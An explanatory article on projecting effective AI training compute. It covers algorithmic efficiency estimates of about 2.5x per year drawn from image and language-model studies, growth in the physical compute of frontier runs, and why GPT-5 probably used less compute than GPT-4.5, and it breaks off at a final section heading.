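# Projecting effective training compute at an algorithmic efficiency gain of 2.5x per year

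## What is effective training compute, and how is it projected?

Effective training compute measures the size of an AI training run, adjusted for improvements in training methods. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, multiplied by how much more efficient training methods have become since a stated reference date. A developer can get a better model by buying more computation or by finding a method that gets more out of the computation it already has. Because these two kinds of progress can partly substitute for each other, forecasters combine them into one number, which gives them a single trend to extend.

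At an efficiency gain of 2.5x per year, the computation needed for a given result falls by 60% each year, and after five years it is about 1% of the original amount. Moore's law, in the version where chips double in efficiency every two years, is a gain of only about 1.4x per year.

### FLOP, loss and scaling laws

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. During a training run, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on its training data. The total number of FLOP in the run is its physical training compute. (FLOP/s is a measure of chip speed.) For language models, this total is approximately C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, in the training data. Training a model with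 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, commonly written as 6e24 in this field.

Language models first go through pre-training, a general stage in which they learn to predict text. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then shapes the pre-trained model's abilities. Most measurements of efficiency concern pre-training, partly because it has a convenient score, the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text.

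A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part of it that scaling cannot remove. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and the dataset grow. With α at about 0.34, the usual central estimate, doubling the number of parameters removes only about a fifth of the middle term. Steady improvement therefore requires multiplying compute repeatedly, which is why researchers describe compute growth in factors and orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

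### The efficiency multiplier

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains algorithmic progress in its newsletter in terms of a graph of performance against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Using more compute moves a developer up along the curve, while a better method shifts the curve to the left. After the shift, a developer can get the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. The efficiency multiplier is the horizontal size of the shift, or how many times less compute current methods need than those of the reference date for the same result.

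Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, trained a series of newer designs on the ImageNet image collection and counted the FLOP each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. They also gave an early definition of effective compute, which compares the compute used to train 2018's models with the compute needed to scale up 2012's models to the same abilities. Scaling up allows more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that." Effective FLOP are therefore the hypothetical operations that a developer limited to the old methods would have had to perform.

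The multiplier includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms. Cleaner or better-chosen text also lets a model reach a given loss with less compute, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the two effects. The multiplier excludes gains from better chips, which make each FLOP cheaper and so let developers buy more of them, because physical compute already includes those gains. Counting them again in the multiplier would badly distort the result. In a public competition that Hernandez and Brown cite, the dollar cost of training an image model to a certain accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, whereas they measured a tenfold reduction in the FLOP needed for the same accuracy.

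One difficulty with the definition is deciding what counts as the same result. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the pace Hernandez and Brown measured could vary by around a factor of ten, depending on whether the accuracy threshold is easy or hard. Early models need only a little more compute than later ones to reach an easy threshold, so better methods seem to contribute little, but they might need almost any amount to reach a hard one, which makes better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

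Estimates of algorithmic progress may also depend on the direction of comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a short online note, distinguishes how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a 2024 model from how much less compute the methods of 2024 need to match a 2020 model. The two answers may differ, especially over long spans, and there is little experimental evidence on the size of the gap. Forecasts of effective compute need the first answer, but measurements like the AlexNet one give the second.

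A related distinction is between catch-up progress and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached, while frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to the most capable models of the day. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability by a large factor. But according to the Epoch AI post, it does not let the largest training run exceed the teacher's capabilities. A multiplier that includes distilled models will therefore overstate frontier progress.

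### The projection formula

A projection needs one known training run and two yearly growth factors:

C_eff(t) = C(t) × A(t)

C(t) = C0 × g^(t − t0)

A(t) = a^(t − t_ref)

C_eff(t) is the effective training compute of the largest run at time t, with t in years. C(t) is that run's physical compute, which starts at C0 on date t0 and grows by a factor g each year. A(t) is the efficiency multiplier, which equals 1 at the reference date t_ref and grows by a factor a each year.

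If g = 4.2 and a = 2.5, effective compute grows 4.2 × 2.5 = 10.5 times in a year, because the largest run uses 4.2 times as many FLOP and each FLOP achieves as much as 2.5 did a year earlier. This value of g is within the range of 4–5x per year that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends as a summary of recent growth. In orders of magnitude, physical growth contributes 0.62 a year and efficiency 0.40, for a total of 1.02.

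Suppose a developer completes a training run of 1e26 FLOP two years after the reference date. The multiplier is then 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, so the run counts as 6.25e26 effective FLOP. If the largest run a year later uses 4.2e26 FLOP, the multiplier is 15.6 and that run counts as about 6.6e27 effective FLOP, 10.5 times the earlier figure.

t0 and t_ref are separate dates. A forecaster who starts from a 2024 run but counts efficiency gains from 2022 must include two years of gains in that run's effective compute. Leaving out those gains makes every later figure too low by a factor of 6.25.

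Published estimates use the same calculation. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years, for a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Ho and colleagues multiplied a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute since 2014 by a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, for a total increase of about 22 billion-fold. Physical compute contributed about 6 of those 10.3 orders of magnitude, which is more than half.

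Ho and colleagues split the efficiency multiplier into two parts, how effectively a method uses each parameter and how effectively it uses each token of data. Since compute is proportional to parameters times data, the growth rates of the two efficiencies add. If each efficiency doubled every 18 months, effective compute would double every nine months.

Because growth compounds, the choice of factors matters a good deal over longer periods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has recently grown about 5x per year, and calculates that five more years at that rate would make training runs roughly 3,000 times larger. An efficiency gain of 2.5x per year over the same five years would multiply that by another 98, increasing effective compute about 300,000 times.

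### Converting doubling times

Researchers often report a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. For algorithmic efficiency, this is also how long the compute needed for a fixed result takes to halve. A doubling time of d months means the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) per year.

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Natural-log rate per year |
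|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.68x | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 9 months | 2.52x | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 8 months | 2.83x | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 4.00x | 0.60 | 1.39 |

A rate of 2.5x per year therefore means a doubling time of about nine months. The last column gives continuous growth rates because some papers, including *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), use them. In that form, a nine-month doubling time is a rate of 0.92 per year. Percentages can also be confusing. Erdil and Besiroglu convert a 16-month halving time into growth of 68.2% per year, which is a yearly factor of 1.68.

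The average annual gain over n years is the nth root of the total gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple gauge of algorithmic efficiency: the training time needed to match the pre-training loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Better methods cut that time 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The seventh root of 700 is about 2.55, so the average gain is close to 2.5x per year, though this figure is for a model that is tiny by present standards.

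A growth rate of 2.5x per year can also describe other quantities. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), an online dashboard, lists 2.5x per year, a doubling time of nine months and 0.40 orders of magnitude per year for the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That figure doesn't measure improvements in training methods, and its match with the efficiency figure is a coincidence.

### Why the reference date matters

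Since the multiplier equals 1 at the reference date by definition, moving that date changes every figure in effective FLOP. Hernandez and Brown count from 2012 and Ho and colleagues from 2014, while a forecasting model that Epoch AI released in 2023 states its requirements in terms of 2023 methods. Consider one run of 1e26 physical FLOP in 2025, at a steady 2.5x per year:

| Reference date | Efficiency multiplier in 2025 | Effective FLOP |
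|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.25 | 6.25e26 |
| 2014 | about 24,000 | 2.4e30 |
| 2012 | about 149,000 | 1.5e31 |

Each row describes the same training run and the same resulting model. A claim such as "1e29 effective FLOP by 2025" is therefore undefined until someone specifies the reference year, and the choice of year can make it comfortably true or clearly false. The text of Epoch AI's forecasting model refers to 2023 methods, but its equation sets the multiplier to 1 in 2022. At 2.5x per year, even this one-year difference moves the result by 0.4 orders of magnitude.

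### Two assumptions in the formula

The first assumption is that the multiplier is the same at every scale. A(t) depends only on the date, so a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 in a small experiment must do the same in the largest run. On the graph, the old and new curves must be parallel. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models progress this way for simplicity, with one coefficient that works like a constant multiplier on pre-training compute.

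A single number can describe the efficiency gain at every scale only if loss falls with compute at the same rate under old and new methods. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−α) under old methods and as C^(−α′) under new ones. To match the loss that new methods reach with compute C, old methods need C times a multiplier proportional to C^(α′/α − 1). If the exponents are equal, the multiplier is constant. If the new exponent is 10% larger, the multiplier grows by 26% with every tenfold increase in compute.

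In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the efficiency multiplier as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The A(t) in a forecast is f at one chosen value of C. If the multiplier is the same at every scale, changing the reference date rescales all the figures equally and doesn't change the growth rate. If the multiplier varies with scale, the growth rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments point to large scale-dependent gains in the past, and they show that progress can look exponential against one older method and nonexistent against another.

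The second assumption is that the yearly factor a stays constant. Long projections depend heavily on this assumption. Ho and colleagues got their total gain of 22,000-fold by extending a fitted rate across nine years, and never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Epoch AI's forecasting model relaxes the assumption by adding a ceiling. If v is the multiplier that steady growth would give and l is the ceiling, the model uses l × (1 − exp(−v/l)), which is almost equal to v while v is small and levels off as v approaches and passes l. The ceiling comes from a poll of the institute's own staff, with a median of about five orders of magnitude, so it is little more than an informed guess. At 2.5x per year, efficiency would take about 13 years to gain that much, so the capped and uncapped versions give practically the same answer over two or three years. For short projections, the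 value of a matters far more than the ceiling, and newer estimates of a differ several-fold.

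## Where does the figure of 2.5x per year come from?

The figure of 2.5x per year comes from a 2022 study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu. Using a regression, they estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, which is equivalent to 2.5x per year. Two years earlier, Hernandez and Brown had found a slower rate with a simpler method. In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied a similar regression to language models and found a somewhat faster rate. All three studies cover models released by 2023, and the two regression estimates have wide error margins.

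### Matching AlexNet: 1.7x per year

Hernandez and Brown calculated how much compute newer designs needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, which meant having the right label among the model's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. For each design, they multiplied the FLOP needed to process one training image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the dataset before the model reached that accuracy. AlexNet needed 90 passes at about 0.77 billion FLOP per image. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient design in the comparison, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. That is about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations in each, which together give the 44-fold reduction in training compute.

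Over seven years, this comes to a doubling time of 16 months, or 1.7x per year. Hernandez and Brown gave no confidence interval. Their trend line follows only the most efficient design at each date, and some newer designs needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more, though it could reach a higher final accuracy.

The total also depended on details of training. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each training step adjusts the model, often raised the newer designs' measured efficiency two to four times. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold. Errors of this size change the yearly rate less than the total, because they are spread over seven years. Even if the true saving were only 11-fold, a quarter of the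 published figure, the rate would still be 1.4x per year.

Hernandez and Brown thought their estimate was probably too low, partly because they had done little to tune the newer designs for a target as easy as AlexNet's accuracy. Their method also misses whatever advances first made that accuracy feasible, because it starts counting only once a capability exists. Progress in machine translation looked much faster. In 2017, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled about every six months. But they had only six such comparisons, and two of them, on the games Go and Dota, covered a year or less of work by a single research group, so there is too little evidence to show which rate is typical.

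### The regression behind 2.5x per year

Erdil and Besiroglu dropped the fixed target and fitted a formula to models of all accuracies. They worked from a dataset of 124 image classifiers and recorded each one's accuracy, date, training compute and number of training images. They used the results from the original publications and left out later re-implementations, which they considered unreliable. Their formula, without its noise term, is:

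accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

c = k0 + k_year × (year − 2012) + k_compute × ln(compute)

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The term d has the same form as c, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the formula multiplies the two curves, a shortage of either compute or data holds accuracy down.

Doubling the compute raises c by k_compute × ln 2, while a year of better methods raises it by k_year without extra compute. The doubling time is how long better methods take to raise c as much as one doubling of compute does, which is ln 2 × k_compute / k_year years. To measure the uncertainty, Erdil and Besiroglu bootstrapped the estimate, refitting the formula to many random resamples of their data. The mean doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months.

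The paper doesn't give a yearly rate, but a doubling time of 8.95 months is equivalent to 2^(12/8.95) = 2.53x per year. The same calculation turns the interval into a range of about 1.4x to 10x per year. Over three years, the total gain would be less than threefold at the low end and more than a thousandfold at the high end.

The digit after the decimal point in 2.5x means very little. The coefficients that fit the full dataset best are 0.159 for k_year and 0.154 for k_compute, which give a doubling time of 8.1 months and a rate of 2.8x per year. The published average doubling time is longer, probably because a few resampled datasets gave very slow progress and raised the average. The data were also so limited that some fits produced unrealistic values unless Erdil and Besiroglu included a mild assumption that most of the coefficients were close to zero.

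The study also doesn't show that the rate was steady. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few models, most of them recent, to estimate a separate rate for each year. They warn against reading their results as evidence that the rate was constant.

They offer two explanations for why their rate was so much faster than Hernandez and Brown's. The first is that AlexNet's accuracy was too easy a target. Their table of halving times only partly supports this. Counting only the model's first guess, the halving time is 0.67 months for a very hard target of 88% accuracy and 7.7 months for a target of 60%, which is close to AlexNet's level. Even at the easy target, progress is about twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure. The second explanation is that re-implementations of old models benefit from faster modern software, which hides some of the progress.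 This doesn't fit their data well, because they mostly calculated compute from each model's design, and faster software doesn't change the number of FLOP that a design requires. Part of the gap remains unexplained, but the two results don't contradict each other, because 16 months is well inside their interval.

### Extending the method to language models

Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers. They had enough information to analyze 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023. They limited each paper to three models so that a few large studies would not dominate. The scores were perplexities on three standard collections of English text, two of which consist of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower value means better prediction.

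Their augmented scaling law starts from the loss formula in the previous section, L = E + p/N^α + q/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. It then replaces N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with time:

N_eff = N × e^(r_N × (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(r_D × (Y − Y0))

Y is the model's publication date and Y0 is the reference date. The rates r_N and r_D describe how quickly methods improve at using parameters and data. Substituting these into the loss formula gives:

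L = E + (p/N^α) × e^(−u × (Y − Y0)) + (q/D^β) × e^(−v × (Y − Y0))

where u = α × r_N and v = β × r_D. For a model of fixed size, each of the two avoidable parts of the loss shrinks by a constant percentage every year.

The fit estimates how quickly the loss falls with size (α and β) and with time (u and v). Dividing each time parameter by the matching size parameter gives the rates of progress, r_N = u/α and r_D = v/β. The two rates add, so the doubling time of effective compute is ln 2 / (r_N + r_D).

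The March 2024 preprint's central estimates for parameter efficiency are α = 0.068 and u = 0.004, which give a growth rate of 0.06 per year. Its estimates for data efficiency are β = 0.040 and v = 0.036, which give 0.90 per year. The two rates sum to 0.96 per year, a doubling time of 8.7 months. Bootstrapping gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), or 2.7x per year (1.8x to 6.3x).

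Neither u nor v is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Across the resampled datasets, one tends to rise when the other falls, and only their combined effect is reasonably well determined. The example therefore doesn't establish that nearly all the progress came from better use of data. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu had found the opposite pattern, with most of the gains coming from better use of compute.

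The values of α and β are also far below the usual estimates of around 0.3. Ho and colleagues suggest that this is because about 80% of their models with known compute used between 4e17 and 1e22 FLOP, a range in which steep and shallow scaling laws look similar. Low values raise the estimated rates of progress, because α and β are the denominators in those rates. If loss falls slowly with scale, it takes a lot of extra compute to match even a small yearly improvement. In an extreme case, a simpler version of the formula, with total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data, gave an exponent of 0.004 and a doubling time of one to five months. The team rejected this version as implausible, and it also predicted the scores of models left out of the fit very badly.

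They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted such left-out models. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation. It sets E, the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, to zero, because they could not estimate it precisely from the data. Including E gave an estimate of 8.8 months, so this choice had little effect.

In the conference version of the paper, from later in 2024, Ho and colleagues changed their preferred estimate to 6.1 months, or 3.9x per year. When they pooled the results of different versions of the formula, they got 7.5 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months. The abstract rounds this to "approximately every 8 months", with an interval of about 2 to 22. The team advises scepticism about the fast end of the pooled interval, which would mean progress of more than 100x per year.

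| Study | Doubling time | Interval | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 16 months | none given | 1.7x | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 8.95 months | 3.55–25.40 (95%) | 2.5x | 1.4x–10x |
| Ho and colleagues, text, preprint | 8.4 months | 4.5–14.3 (95%) | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, text, conference version, preferred | 6.1 months | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9x | 2.1x–12x |
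| Ho and colleagues, text, conference version, pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7–22.5 (90%) | 3.0x | 1.4x–130x |

A rate of 2.5x per year is within every interval in the table and lower than all the central estimates for language models. The similar results for images and text provide weaker confirmation than independent studies would, because the studies share authors and use nearly the same method. A flaw in that method would probably affect both.

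Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct check, closer to Hernandez and Brown's method. They looked for later models that matched an older model's score and compared the compute used. In the conference version, this gave doubling times of 11.7 and 16.6 months for two reference models, or about 2.0x and 1.7x per year. The preprint had used three reference models and found 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months. The team puts little weight on these figures because they depend heavily on the choice of reference model and few later models have known compute. Still, the slower results are a reason not to treat the regression estimates as conclusive.

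### What the method cannot separate

The biggest problem is that newer models also tended to use more training compute. Suppose every model from 2016 were small and every model from 2022 large. A formula in which scale matters a lot and methods barely improve would then fit about as well as one in which scale matters less and methods improve quickly. Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at exceptions, such as small recent models and unusually large old ones. Epoch AI lists this among the main limitations in its own summary of the study.

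The estimate depends heavily on reasonable choices about how to count training data and which models to include. Ho and colleagues normally defined D as the size of the training dataset. When they instead counted every token a model processed, including repeats, and dropped models whose number of passes was unknown, the median doubling time fell to 3.5 months, or 11x per year. When they kept those models and assumed a single pass, it rose to 9.1 months, or 2.5x per year.

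They also repeated the fit without any transformers. The central estimate barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that methods got worse, so the remaining half of the dataset was not enough to establish that there had been any progress. It is therefore unclear how much of the measured trend was steady improvement and how much came from the switch to transformers.

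Old models were also often badly trained. The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 implies that developers should keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters roughly constant as they scale up. That ratio varies by more than five orders of magnitude in the dataset. The formula can in principle allow for this, since it treats parameters and data separately, but only if its exponents are right. It has no term for poor tuning or other avoidable mistakes. If such mistakes were more common in earlier years, their decline shows up in the fit as an improvement in methods. That is partly fair, because learning to train models well is a kind of progress. But gains from correcting mistakes are less useful for a forecast than gains from new ideas, because developers can correct each mistake only once.

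Changes in testing have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by about 10%, and argue that changes in evaluation are unlikely to produce a trend that large. But some of the one-off changes they list have much larger effects. In one experiment, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut a model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to almost four years of progress at that rate. In another model, splitting text into pieces of words instead of whole words cut perplexity by about 30%. Such changes would add only noise if they were spread evenly over the period, but they would bias the estimate if many developers adopted them at around the same time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the switch to word pieces may exaggerate progress from the first GPT models onwards.

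Newer models can also use more of the preceding text when they predict the next word. Rough calculations by Ho and colleagues suggest that the yearly reduction in loss from this longer context was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

The team also tested whether the pace changed within the period by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year, using each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They don't regard this as strong evidence of an acceleration, though they could easily have missed a smaller one with the data they had.

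The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues tested a version in which methods improve only by changing the exponents α and β over time. It predicted about as poorly as versions with no progress at all, so they concluded that this kind of improvement was negligible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues cast doubt on that conclusion.

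Finally, these estimates cover only pre-training. Ho and colleagues leave out fine-tuning, methods that let a model search for an answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. These techniques can greatly improve a model's performance on mathematics or programming without changing how well it predicts Wikipedia text. The estimates also exclude distilled models and models that look up information in an external database. A rate of 2.5x per year is therefore a poor guide to how much more a developer can do with a given amount of compute once post-training is included, and that total gain could be considerably larger.

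### How much came from scale and how much from methods

Both regression studies also divide past progress between larger training runs and better methods. The split depends on whether compute or new methods are added to an old model first. The studies therefore use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders.

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25% to 70% of the improvement in image recognition to better methods, depending on which models they compared. They attributed 30% to 55% to compute and 10% to 30% to data. Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to scale, meaning more parameters and data, and 5% to 40% to better methods.

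The share due to methods also fell over time. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues credit better methods with 44% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (an older design that processes text one token at a time) and an improved 2016 version. They credit methods with only about 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and OpenAI's GPT-3. These percentages come from a single set of best-fit coefficients, and the team offers them only as an illustration.

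Ho and colleagues think the smaller share more likely reflects developers increasing compute much faster, especially around 2018 and 2019, than methods improving more slowly. They found no slowdown after 2018 in their estimated doubling times. The share can fall even when methods improve at a constant rate. An efficiency gain of 2.5x per year supplies 57% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, if physical compute doubles each year, but only 40% if it quadruples.

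## How fast does physical training compute grow?

The physical compute used in the largest AI training runs grew about 4x to 5x per year from 2020 to early 2025. The rate since then is uncertain because the leading companies rarely publish their compute figures and outside estimates have become scarce. At the earlier pace, the largest run would reach 1e29 physical FLOP between late 2028 and spring 2029.

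### Estimating the compute of one run

Researchers have two main ways to estimate a run's compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills in its database of AI models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large runs. Training compute C can also be estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When a developer has published both numbers, Epoch AI prefers this formula because it doesn't require a guess about utilization.

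Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful check because the details needed for both methods are public. Epoch AI reports that Meta used 16,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. If utilization was 40%, the total is:

16,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 6.2e6 ≈ 4.0e25 FLOP

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the other formula gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP. The two results are within about 5% of each other.

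Training compute is harder to estimate for most leading models. If a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how scores rise with compute among models whose compute it knows. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

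### The largest known runs

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated FLOP | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | secondhand reports of hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | parameters and tokens |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | hardware, training time and company statements |
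| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5e26 | scaled up from Grok 3 |

All of these estimates come from Epoch AI, and some are shaky. The one for GPT-4.5 is probably several times too low. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on compute trends, works from the hardware instead. It assumes that OpenAI and xAI each used about 100,000 H100s for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, respectively, which suggests roughly 3e26 FLOP for each model.

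The figure for Grok 4 may be somewhat high. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours. At peak 16-bit speed, that much chip time would supply 8.9e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 implies a utilization of 56%. The usual 30–50% would give 2.7e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. xAI may have reached 56% by doing part of the training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. An error of this size doesn't matter much for a long projection, because compute growing at 4x per year doubles in six months.

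### The growth rate

Estimated training compute rises 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4 in 2.3 years, or about 3.9x per year. Stopping at Grok 3, five months earlier, gives about 5x per year. The rate is even more sensitive to the estimate for GPT-4. If the true figure were three times as high or a third as high, the rate to Grok 4 would be 2.4x or 6.3x per year, respectively. Epoch AI's methods page puts GPT-4 in its least certain class, where the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in each direction.

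Fitting a trend to many models reduces the influence of any one estimate. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier models has grown 4.2x per year since 2018, with an 80% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Its *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4x per year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. Epoch AI's most recent figure, for frontier language models since 2020, is 5x per year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is therefore at the low end of the published trends but doesn't contradict them.

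We can infer little about 2026 from these trends. A September 2026 summary from Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, 14 months after its release. At 4x to 5x growth per year, the largest run should by then have reached about 2.5e27 to 3.3e27 FLOP. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You notes that the institute has limited data after early 2025 for closed frontier models, whose developers keep such details private. No public estimate of training compute appears to exist for the leading closed models of 2026. If no run had exceeded Grok 4 by September 2026, average growth since GPT-4 would have fallen to about 2.5x per year.

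### What the growth consists of

A developer can increase training compute by spending more or by getting more FLOP for each dollar. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), estimates that spending grows about 2.6x per year and FLOP per dollar about 1.35x, so training compute grows about 3.5x. He expects future growth to be roughly 3.5x per year, or possibly much less, rather than the 4.5x Epoch AI was reporting at the time.

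Part of the difference comes from the length of training runs. Longer runs get more FLOP out of the same chips, but Greenblatt doubts that runs will keep getting longer. Researchers discover better methods while a long run is under way, and that run can't use them, so faster algorithmic progress favors shorter runs.

Epoch AI's dashboard gives more recent and higher figures for both parts, with training costs rising 3.5x per year and AI chip performance per dollar rising 1.49x per year since 2023. Multiplying them gives 5.2x per year, close to Epoch's trend of 5x for training compute. But the two rates may not cover the same years, and chip performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In both breakdowns, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

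Epoch AI also broke down the growth since 2018 by physical quantity. The number of chips in a run grew 1.69x per year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These multiply to 3.6x rather than 4.2x because the data for each quantity come from somewhat different sets of models. Utilization seems to have risen about 1.1x per year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

Training time is the component of compute growth with the clearest limit. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI estimates that runs are getting 1.4x longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036), and it considers runs longer than that unlikely. Once runs stop getting longer, compute can grow only as fast as the combined speed of the chips, which has been rising about 2.4x per year. Developers would have to expand their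 clusters faster to make up the difference.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

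The newsletter's explanation is that post-training had become the better investment. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In the newsletter's example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result. The exact saving is uncertain because it depends on the benchmark and is estimated from limited data.

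OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too many experiments and too much high-quality training data at a time when Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

Developers can hold down total compute by scaling post-training only for a while. According to one estimate in the newsletter, they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. In the $2 million example, post-training would cost $200 million after eight months, as much as the original pre-training. From then on, any large increase in post-training would also increase the total substantially. This is the main reason Epoch AI expected compute growth to resume and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. The argument is plausible,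 but it can't be checked without a public estimate of GPT-6's compute.

The fall also applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of that presumably paid for experiments and other models, since the newsletter estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than $500 million.

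In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 5x per year. A projection that starts from Grok 4 therefore describes the largest run at the time, and the most capable model may have used considerably less compute.

### Limits on growth to 2030

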